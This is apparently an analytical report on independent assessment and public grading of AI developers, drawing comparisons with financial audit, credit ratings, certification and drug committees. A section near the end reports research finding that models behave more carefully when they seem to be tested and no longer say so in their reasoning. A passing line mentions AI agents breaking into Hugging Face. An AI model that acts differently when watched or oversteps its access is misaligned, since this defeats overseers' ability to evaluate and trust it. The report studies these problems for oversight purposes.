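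Release dates currently tend to limit outside reviews. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four, according to a SecureBio disclosure that NPR cites. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

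An assessor with four days is unlikely to find a subtle problem, and has little time to persuade anyone to act on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames such short evaluations on the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that specify how extensive outside evaluations must be. A required minimum length would help even if the law didn't penalize companies for the results.

### From silence to a detailed report

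Homewood and colleagues also set out four levels of disclosure after a review:

| What the developer discloses | What it gains | What outsiders lose or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Staff may speak more openly to the reviewer, and a bad result does no public damage | They get no assurance at all |
| That a review took place, perhaps with the overall result | Some credit for having had one | They can't tell what the reviewer checked or found |
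| A summary report | A stronger reputation if the result is good | They see the main findings, but may suspect that the summary leaves out the worst |
| A detailed report with planned follow-up | The most credibility, at the highest cost in secrets and legal review | They can check whether the developer did what it promised |

A developer can disclose different amounts to different audiences. In the middle package that Homewood and colleagues suggest, the public learns the overall result, while large customers, industry bodies and government get a confidential summary. In the most demanding package, the public gets the summary and the other groups get the details. The nuclear industry is more secretive. Its international association of operators keeps the results of its reviews confidential, although a plant may disclose that a review took place.

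An employee who knows the report will stay confidential may be more willing to admit that a test was skipped. A confidential list of recommendations could therefore do more than a published grade to help the developer fix its problems, but it doesn't inform anyone else.

The second level is the most open to abuse. Homewood and colleagues' least demanding package would let the company decide after a review whether to disclose the result. A company with that choice will tend to announce its passes and say only that "an independent review took place" after a failure. Informed readers would soon learn to treat a missing result as a bad sign, but many customers would not. A developer can avoid this by announcing, before the review begins, what it will disclose. Platforms under the DSA must publish the auditor's report whatever it concludes.

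The reviewer should also write the summary, as Homewood and colleagues say is common in finance, because a developer asked to summarise its own failure would probably play it down.

### Which ratings force someone to act

The schemes differ most in what happens without anybody's further decision:

| Scheme | What the assessor delivers | What follows automatically | What someone still has to decide |
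|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly DSA audit | A conclusion on each obligation, an overall opinion and recommendations | If the result is not positive, the platform must respond within a month | The platform decides what to adopt, and the Commission whether to investigate |
| Audit of Temu's plan | A check on whether Temu carried it out | Nothing | The Commission decides whether the measures reduce the risk |
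| EU Code of Practice | Test results | The developer reports them to the AI Office | The developer decides whether to release, and the AI Office whether to act |
| SB 53 | Nothing, unless the developer hires an assessor | Nothing | The state decides whether to seek a penalty for a broken framework |
| White House Accord | An assessment in no fixed format | Nothing | The developer decides what to do |
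| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Findings that they may publish | Nothing | Anthropic decides what to redact and what to change |
| A delay rule for key areas | A verdict on each area | The listed actions wait | The developer decides whether it accepts the finding |

Most of the automatic consequences in the table depend on verdicts. A rule such as "do not release until compliant" needs a yes-or-no result, and even the DSA's three-way scale matters mainly because it separates "positive" from everything else. Recommendations can trigger a duty to reply, as they do under the DSA, but the recipient does not have to follow them. No scheme in the table attaches a consequence to a grade or a statement of confidence. An assurance level appears only as a condition the auditor must meet before giving a conclusion.

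A legislature could attach consequences to the other formats, for example by requiring a second audit whenever the first offered only limited assurance. But it would have to choose a cutoff on the scale, which would turn the grade or level into a verdict.

### What would happen to Larkfield

If Larkfield's assessor had to follow the DSA's rules, the early release would get a negative conclusion, which would make the whole opinion negative. The rules have no category for partial compliance, so the assessor would have to decide whether the shortfall in each of the 3 partly kept commitments was material. A material shortfall would get a negative conclusion, and any other would get "positive with comments". For the 4 commitments supported only by Larkfield's written statement, the assessor would have to explain why it could not reach a conclusion. It might have to do the same for many of the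 other 12, because the rules require reasonable assurance and six weeks of documents and interviews gave only limited assurance.

Larkfield would then have a month to respond. It could refuse to give its testing team a veto over releases, as long as it explained why and described its alternative, and everyone could read the exchange.

If SB 53 applied to Larkfield, the law would not have required it to hire an assessor. Having hired one, the company would have a document showing that it broke its own framework, and the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for that violation. A company expecting large revenues from an early launch might accept that penalty.

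A delay rule that covered pre-release testing would burden Larkfield more, because its next model would have to wait until the problem was fixed. Larkfield could avoid the delay only by rejecting the finding, which would be hard given a dated record of the release. Without such a rule or a duty to publish, Larkfield could announce that it had completed an independent review of its safety framework and still release the next model on schedule.

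## Do published grades change the conduct of those graded?

Almost no law or contract attaches consequences to outsiders' published grades of AI developers, so the graders have to hope that publicity will be enough. In an IEEE Spectrum article copied into the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Max Tegmark says the first AI Safety Index was meant to give companies an incentive to improve, not to shame anybody. He compares this to universities trying to climb published rankings even if they dislike them. But ranked institutions may also supply inaccurate data. Columbia University admitted in 2022 that it had done so for the U.S. News & World Report ranking, after one of its own mathematicians questioned its second place.

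For a public grade to improve a company's conduct, several things have to go right:

| Step | What must hold |
|---|---|
| An assessor publishes a grade | The grade reflects conduct that matters, and would rise if that conduct improved |
| Readers notice it | They understand the grade, trust the assessor and care about the result |
| Readers act on it | Customers, employees, investors or lawmakers can impose a cost on a company with a low grade |
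| The company responds | The cost is large enough, the company knows what to fix, and fixing it is the easiest way to a better grade |

Executives may also respond to a grade out of pride, without any pressure from readers. Even then, the grade will improve conduct only if it reflects what the company actually does and the company finds it easier to improve than to game the grade.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

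The best-known evidence for public grading comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Conditions there were about as good as they could be for grades to change conduct, since a diner who saw a C could eat next door instead.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the different dates on which cities within the county made the cards compulsory to measure their effect. They found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded, with revenue rising by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and falling by about 1% at those with a C. They also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the cards had reduced admissions by 20%.

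*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the last result using more hospital data, records of illnesses that doctors must report by law, and an improved method. The 20% reduction did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards appeared, so illness in Los Angeles was already unusually high and would probably have fallen without them. The researchers ran the same test on other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, and found the same apparent effect.

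The cards may still have improved kitchens. But the higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of that than they seem, because the inspectors who awarded them knew that a single point could now drop a restaurant below an A. There is good evidence that customers read the grades, but much less that fewer people got sick.

### Why England dropped single-word school grades

Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, used to give every state school one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. These grades probably changed what schools did. *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (Hussain, 2015) compared primary schools that failed an inspection at different points in the year and found that failing led to higher test scores. But schools that failed also faced sanctions, so the study can't isolate the effect of publicity alone.

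In September 2024 the government abolished the overall grade for state schools. Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, said that single headline grades gave parents little information while creating high stakes for schools. Pressure for the change grew after the suicide of Ruth Perry, a head teacher whose school fell from outstanding to inadequate. A coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death. Inspectors had rated the school's teaching good, but safeguarding failings reduced the overall grade to the lowest level, as a weakest-link rule would.

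The report cards that Ofsted introduced in November 2025 have no overall grade. Inspectors rate a school on at least six areas, including achievement, inclusion and leadership, using a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". They separately record whether the school meets safeguarding standards. Teaching unions objected that more grades could mean more pressure.

The AI Safety Index's six domain grades are already something like a report card, but a developer that gets an F faces no sanction. The English evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a similar effect from the Index.

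### Raters who disagree

A company that wants to improve also needs to know what would count as an improvement. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" traced 56% of the disagreement among ESG rating agencies to measurement, meaning that agencies judged the same topic by different indicators. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Another 38% came from scope, since some agencies rated topics that others left out, and only 6% came from weighting. Agencies could therefore agree on every weight and still disagree almost as much. A company with mixed ratings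 can advertise the best one and ignore the rest.

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2022) that funds with a sustainability strategy sold shares in companies after an ESG downgrade and bought them after an upgrade. But the companies changed their practices only in governance, and the researchers found no significant effect on capital spending. This is a warning for people who grade AI developers, because governance is where a company can do most by rewriting its policies.

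### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has now graded AI developers four times, so it is possible to check whether they improved. United Nations University's *AI safety alert tech giants fail crucial safety test* gives most of the first edition's grades, and the Institute's later reports give scores as well:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
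|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
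| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |

All five companies with a known first grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had a higher one seven months later. The Index changed so much in between that the higher grades are not good evidence that it influenced the companies. *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) used nine fewer indicators than the first edition, had a slightly different panel, and took its Safety Frameworks grades from SaferAI. The Institute's own reviewers graded that domain again in the following edition.

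Adding companies to the Index also distorts the trend in its average score. The average fell from 1.40 in July 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026, after the Institute added Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which both scored low. The seven companies in all three of the later editions averaged 1.40, then 1.64, then 1.47. They gained 0.07 points over the year, a small change given that most neighbouring grades are at least 0.3 points apart.

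Z.ai and DeepSeek account for about two-thirds of the seven companies' rise in grades in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) was the first edition to give reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires. The two companies may already have been following those rules. But the guide can't fully explain the rise, since the Institute kept it in July 2026 and DeepSeek still lost most of its gain.

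Replacing a reviewer could also shift scores by this much. If seven people grade every domain and a new reviewer marks one grade lower than the person they replace, every company's overall score falls by 1/7, or about 0.14. The fall would be larger in practice because not every reviewer grades every domain.

Some grade changes reflect real events. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute attributes much of that winter's fall in Current Harms scores to incidents involving ChatGPT. OpenAI fell from a B to a C- in that domain, but the two grades aren't fully comparable because the Institute had also replaced two tests of how well models resist attack with a different set of benchmarks.

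### Who answers the survey

Three companies moved by more than one place in July 2026. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after answering the Institute's survey for the first time in these three editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh after it stopped answering. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth to sixth although its score fell, because xAI and DeepSeek lost more points.

Survey responses probably affected some of the grades. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), 16 of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, the subject of three of the four Governance and Accountability indicators. xAI's grade in that domain fell from a D to an F, and its grade for Information Sharing fell from a C to a D. It already had an F for Current Harms, so reports that its Grok model had generated sexualised images of minors could hardly lower that grade further. Meta's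 grades rose in both Governance and Accountability and Information Sharing, which depend heavily on disclosure. But Meta had also run more tests and published a more detailed framework, so its rise wasn't due only to the survey.

Three of seven companies answered the survey in July 2025, five of eight in December 2025, and five of nine in July 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not answered any of these surveys, although answering would raise their scores. They seem to think that a bad grade does them little harm. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that taking part showed that the companies that answered cared. Participation is evidence that they care about the grade, but they could care about it without changing how they develop models.

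Mistral disputed the standard, complaining that the grading penalises open models. It also told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe would itself be a risk. A fairer method might grade open developers mainly on what they control before release, such as testing and the decision to publish a model's weights. Even this method would not entirely excuse Mistral's grade, since a company can publish a safety framework whether or not its models are open.

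A company can also dismiss the grader. Axios points out that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This makes the grades easier to ignore for an executive or customer who disagrees with the Institute's politics, though it doesn't make the grades wrong.

### The best case for an effect

No developer appears to have publicly cited an Index grade as its reason for changing a practice. Companies rarely like to credit their critics, so this is only weak evidence that the grades had no effect. The most promising candidate for a change the grades influenced is Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy, which tells employees how to report concerns and how the company will protect them.

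In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By December Anthropic had answered the Institute's survey, described its policy and promised to release it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also reported that publication was coming, and the policy was public by July 2026. This timing is consistent with the idea that grades change conduct.

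It fits other explanations equally well. In July 2025, AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, began its own campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the EU's Code of Practice gives publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. Anthropic had also endorsed California's SB 53, which includes protections for whistleblowers.

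The Index may still have helped by giving campaigners something to cite. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* used the Index to argue that the companies' secrecy made neutral assessment impossible. It also listed Mistral among the companies the Index had criticised, which was a mistake because the Institute had not yet graded Mistral. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter.

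The other three companies received the same advice and had not published their policies a year later. Google did describe its investigation procedures in its survey answers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). If the grades did influence Anthropic, which already had the highest grade, they did not have the same effect on the three companies with more to improve.

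OpenAI is a weaker example. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) says that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind partly by posting its whistleblowing policy and sharing information for the Index. But the Institute's report says that OpenAI published the policy only after journalists had revealed its restrictive rules against criticising the company, so the press prompted the disclosure that helped raise the grade.

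### Better documents, worse practices

A company can also keep or improve its grades while dropping something the grader valued, as Anthropic did. In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic for not training on users' data and for being the only company to run a trial with human participants on whether its model helped with biological weapons. By December, the Future of Life Institute had reported that the latest round of risk assessment had no such trial and that Anthropic had started training on users' interactions by default. Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade still rose from a C+ to a B, and its overall score rose by 0.03. In July 2026, no company had run a human trial on the flagship model the Index examined.

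The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade still rose from a C+ to a B-, apparently because reviewers valued its detailed definitions, risk tiers and threat models. There are reasonable arguments for making a pause depend on what competitors do, but the higher grade makes it easy to overlook Anthropic's weaker commitment.

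Meta's overall score rose by 0.22 in the same edition, while its grade for Current Harms, the domain that most directly concerns users, fell from a D+ to a D-. The Institute had just added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which may explain some of the fall. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

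Published documents can still change conduct. According to AIWI, Anthropic states in its whistleblowing policy that employees who internally report breaches of its safety framework are legally protected from retaliation, though AIWI was still trying to establish the legal basis for this. An employee who finds that a colleague skipped a test can cite that policy. The policy improves practice if employees use it and the company then protects them, but a grader cannot tell from its text whether this happens.

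### How far the evidence supports grading AI developers

Public grades probably encourage some developers to disclose more, but the evidence that they make developers safer is much weaker. Researchers studying restaurant grades in Los Angeles had thousands of restaurants to examine and neighbouring counties for comparison, yet the most celebrated finding did not hold up when it was re-examined. The Index covers nine companies and has no comparison group. New laws, lawsuits and security incidents were also changing what those companies did during the same period, so even a fairly large effect from the grades would be hard to detect.

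The Institute could ask each new panel to regrade some of the previous edition's evidence without seeing the old grades. Comparing the two sets of grades would show how much of a change in grades between editions came from the reviewers. The Institute could also report separate trends for what companies publish and what they do, and ask in its survey which practices each company had changed and why.

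Publishing grades is worthwhile even if it only leads companies to disclose more, because later assessors can check what was disclosed. But a government that wants developers to finish their safety tests before release should require them to, because there is no good evidence that a low grade would be enough to make them do so.

### Larkfield's second grade

Suppose an assessor publishes Larkfield's score of 87.5%, which includes half credit for the 3 partly kept commitments, and returns a year later. If Larkfield fell short on those 3 by filing reports late, it could keep them fully by hiring someone to file on time. It would then keep 19 of its 20 commitments and score 95%, even if it had again released a model before finishing the required safeguard test.

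If Larkfield finished its safeguard tests but kept filing its reports late, it would score (17 + 1.5) / 20 = 92.5%. An executive whose bonus depended on the published score would fix the late reporting first.

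## Where do comparisons with audit, credit rating and inspection break down?

Most proposals for assessing AI developers borrow from a field where outsiders examine private information and the public relies on their reports. An audit opinion or a credit rating is useful because of the rules, records and penalties that support it, and an assessor of AI developers can copy the format without having that support.

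### Financial audit

Financial auditors judge accounts against detailed rules that the client did not write and cannot change. If a company counts next year's sales as this year's, its auditor can name the rule it broke. AI assessors have few such rules, so they usually judge a developer against its own framework or their own view of good practice.

Money also gives auditors a common unit. Overstatements of $3 million and $4 million add up to $7 million, which an auditor can compare with the company's profit to decide whether the total is material. An assessor who finds a late report, an unfinished safeguard test and poor protection of model weights cannot add them up directly. The assessor could convert each into expected deaths or dollars, but the probabilities would be so uncertain that the total would mean very little.

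Auditors can also check a client's claims with outsiders who have no stake in them, such as a bank that can confirm how much cash the company holds. But nobody outside an AI developer keeps a separate record of whether its staff finished a test.

Auditors have reason to be careful because investors can sue them and the PCAOB inspects their work and can bar them from auditing listed companies. AI assessors have no equivalent overseer. But these penalties are weaker than they look. The policy analyst Keller Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000. He adds that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would remain. Brundage and colleagues write that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found box-ticking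 and inattention to detail, and that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud.

Brundage and colleagues still defend the comparison, though they don't treat finance as a model in every respect. They think AI assessors can borrow the separation between a company's own statement and the outside check on it, with a developer's published report on a new model taking the place of the accounts. They also point out that modern auditing grew up in the 19th century, when foreign investors were financing American railways, and that the United States tightened its rules on auditors' independence only after the energy company Enron collapsed, so assessors of AI developers need not wait for a complete rulebook. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an assessor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

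This is a good answer to the lack of rules and penalties, because people can create both. It doesn't help with materiality, because no overseer can invent a unit for comparing a skipped test with a late report.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating expresses how likely a borrower is to default. Agencies have rated thousands of companies over many decades, so anyone can count how many in each grade defaulted. Companies with low ratings have defaulted far more often than those with high ones.

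Nobody could check ratings of AI developers against outcomes as they can credit ratings. Suppose a rater correctly gives a high grade to five developers that each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a low grade to five that each have a 1% chance. There is about a 58% chance that none of the ten causes one over ten years (0.999^50 × 0.99^50 ≈ 0.58). In that case, outcomes would not distinguish this rater from a careless one who had swapped the two groups. With 1,000 borrowers in each group and the same yearly chances of default, about 1 borrower in the first group and 10 in the second would default each year, and the careless rater's mistake would soon be obvious.

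Even a long record can mislead when the thing rated is new. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities, and rating agencies gave many of these the top grade, AAA. The agencies knew a great deal about corporate bonds but much less about these securities, and they underestimated how many homeowners would default together if house prices fell across the country. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. AI models are more like those securities than like corporate bonds, because they are new and because developers train them in similar ways, so several could fail for the same reason.

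Scholl blames the agencies' incentives. The banks paid for the ratings, and a bank that faced a sceptical analyst could take its business to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to comply lost market share immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

Older evidence supports him. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did so in 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that while only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap closed. But an agency paid by investors would still have needed a better model of house prices, so issuer payment explains only part of what went wrong in 2008.

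Raters should check their grades against small failures, which may be common enough for this purpose. Developers break commitments, suffer security breaches and lose control of models during tests, and safety engineers in other industries treat such near-misses as early warnings. But as with confidence statements, a rater who predicts small failures well may not predict catastrophes well.

### Product certification

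According to Brundage and colleagues, the mark of UL, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. UL tests only samples, and buyers can trust the mark on the rest because the factory keeps making the same product.

A developer can change an AI system overnight without any customer noticing. Brundage and colleagues report that some companies swap in a weaker or compressed version of a model when their servers are overloaded, without telling evaluators. An assessor may therefore have tested two different models without knowing it.

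The proposed remedy is for the assessor to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and for the conclusion to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Slow-changing matters such as governance get a thorough periodic review. A new release or a serious incident triggers an extra review, and software continuously monitors whatever changes fastest.

Suppose an assessor certifies one of Larkfield's models in March on four conditions:

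1. The weights stay the same.
2. The model cannot run computer code.
3. A filter screens requests about weapons.
4. Nobody has published a reliable way around the filter.

If Larkfield connects the model in April to a tool that runs code, the certificate lapses until the assessor has tested the two together. If Larkfield adjusts the filter slightly, the assessor might only downgrade the certificate from "safeguards tested" to "earlier safeguards tested". The fourth condition can fail even if Larkfield changes nothing, because a stranger can post a trick online, a problem that manufacturers of products such as toasters rarely have.

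Someone has to notice when a condition fails. If the assessor relies on Larkfield to report changes, the company that benefits from the certificate decides when it ends. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early tool that checks from outside whether a model's "fingerprint" has changed. It could show that Larkfield had altered the model, but not whether the alteration was dangerous, and it could not check a model that only employees use. The assessor also has to decide how large a change must be to cancel the certificate. If every small update cancels it, the certificate will almost never be valid and customers will stop looking at it.

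Certifiers in other industries already deal with change. They revisit factories, manufacturers have to resubmit redesigned products, and regulators order recalls. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. It was a modified version of an aircraft that regulators had first approved in the 1960s, and by then the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. An expiring certificate for an AI model could fail in the same way if the developer's own staff decided which changes were significant.

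### Nuclear peer review

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many from other companies' plants, to inspect and rate each plant. It does not publish the ratings.

Such secrecy would normally make a rating useless, but the people who see INPO's ratings have strong reasons to act on them. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's insurance covers, federal law requires the operators of all other reactors to contribute, and each can owe more than $100 million per reactor. The operators also own a mutual insurer that uses INPO's findings when setting premiums. Executives learn one another's ratings at a closed meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people who might have to pay for an accident there. If these pressures fail, the Nuclear Regulatory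 Commission can shut the plant.

Hardly any of this is true of AI developers. No law makes Anthropic pay for an accident at OpenAI. The two companies compete for the same customers, while most American power companies had local monopolies when they created INPO. A visiting engineer from a rival AI developer could also take home secrets worth billions of dollars. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar institute for offshore drilling and saw the same difficulty, because oil companies compete and guard their technology. Insurers are not ready for their role either. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies.

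One AI developer's failure can damage the reputation of the others, even though they don't share the bill for it. In 2008 a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, which put thousands of babies in hospital. Brundage and colleagues describe at least a decade of distrust of Chinese milk in general. AI developers had a comparable experience after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes METR's report on the break-in as laying the groundwork for a national panic over AI safety, which affected the whole industry.

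So each developer has a stake in its rivals' safety, but the milk industry had that stake too, and it didn't stop the producer. Nuclear operators have turned theirs into insurance premiums and liabilities that a finance director can see. Until AI developers do something similar, a confidential peer review would put little pressure on an AI company to act on the findings.

### Drug advisory committees

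The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote, usually in public, on a question such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. Audrey Zhang and two colleagues found that it disagreed with about 22% of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015. Manufacturers still take the committees seriously, because they cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

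METR makes its recommendations to Anthropic, the company that wants to release the model. The equivalent in medicine would be a committee that advised a drug's manufacturer and left it to decide whether to sell the drug. The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the developer does not need permission to release one.

Assessors can be ignored even when they have legal power. In November 2020, an FDA committee considered whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three committee members resigned. But the vote and the reasons for it were public, so doctors and patients knew that the experts had disagreed with the regulator.

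A company's board could arguably fill the FDA's role. OpenAI has said that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. This is better than leaving the decision to the executives who set the launch date, but a committee of the developer's own board is still much more like the manufacturer than the FDA. A developer could at least have its advisers vote publicly, as the FDA's do, which requires no new law.

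### A system that recognises the test

An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know. Restaurants, by contrast, clean up deliberately when they expect an inspector, and in 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests. Investigators exposed the cheating by driving the cars on ordinary roads, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible.

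In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. According to Krywko, the differences were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, models gave more cautious answers and their reasoning was longer and more critical. This change in behaviour is harder to spot in newer models because they no longer write in their reasoning that they recognise the person, as older models sometimes did.

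An assessor might therefore see slightly more careful behaviour than the public does, though this doesn't show that the models were hiding anything dangerous. A stronger version of the effect would undermine the sampling that ordinary audits depend on. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it doesn't recognise as tests and never in those it does. If it recognises no tests, an assessor needs 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognises nine in ten, only 0.5% of tests show a failure and the assessor needs 598. If it recognises every test, the assessor will see no failures however many tests are run.

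Evaluators disagree about how far this has gone. NPR quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. In the same report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Both could be right, since a model might recognise most tests without pursuing such a goal.

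The obvious remedy is to observe the system in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, wants assessors to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Assessors should probably both run tests and sample real use, then compare the results, because a large gap between them is a warning sign. When they cannot observe real use, they should state less confidence in a clean result, however many tests they have run.

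### Who pays and who chooses

Scholl cites the mortgage ratings to criticize a proposal by Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom. Freedman wants the government to set safety standards in terms of outcomes and to license private verifiers. Developers who volunteer and obtain a certificate from one of these verifiers would get some protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar scheme, in which the private regulator could also penalize developers.

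Freedman argues that licensed verifiers would insulate technical facts from politics, and that competition among them would improve the science of measuring safety. To guard against leniency, the government could withdraw the licence of a verifier that failed to deliver the required outcomes. Scholl replies that verifiers will compete on speed and price and do only the minimum the government demands. Customers would object if a builder ignored the fire code, but they may not object to lax verification of a model, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. Scholl also doubts that facts can stay out of politics, citing vaccines.

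His argument about incentives is convincing, and more so because disasters are rare. A government that judges verifiers by outcomes could wait many years before a bad outcome gave it a reason to act.

Scholl is less convincing about the usual remedy, assigning verifiers at random. He says this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make the scheme work, but verifiers can compete for something other than the developer's favour. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had a second team repeat some of the measurements, and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit,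 and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again. Assessors of AI developers can likewise recheck facts such as whether a test came before a release, but they can't check an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe this way. Random assignment and rewards for accuracy would therefore be most useful in compliance reviews.

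Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors being paid by the companies they review. They list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, large customers and an industry levy as other possible sources of money. Insurers have good reason to want accurate assessments because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But the researchers don't recommend any of these arrangements because there is little evidence about how well they work. They do recommend standard terms, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. As a warning about conflicts of interest, they cite Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

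Developers currently influence assessors less through money than through access. Even an unpaid assessor such as METR needs developers to grant it access. Brundage and colleagues point out that an assessor that hopes to see the next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. The agreements that developers signed in late 2026 give them considerable control over access.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its first assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies how models work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing costs. It approves each team member, decides on requests for more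 access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

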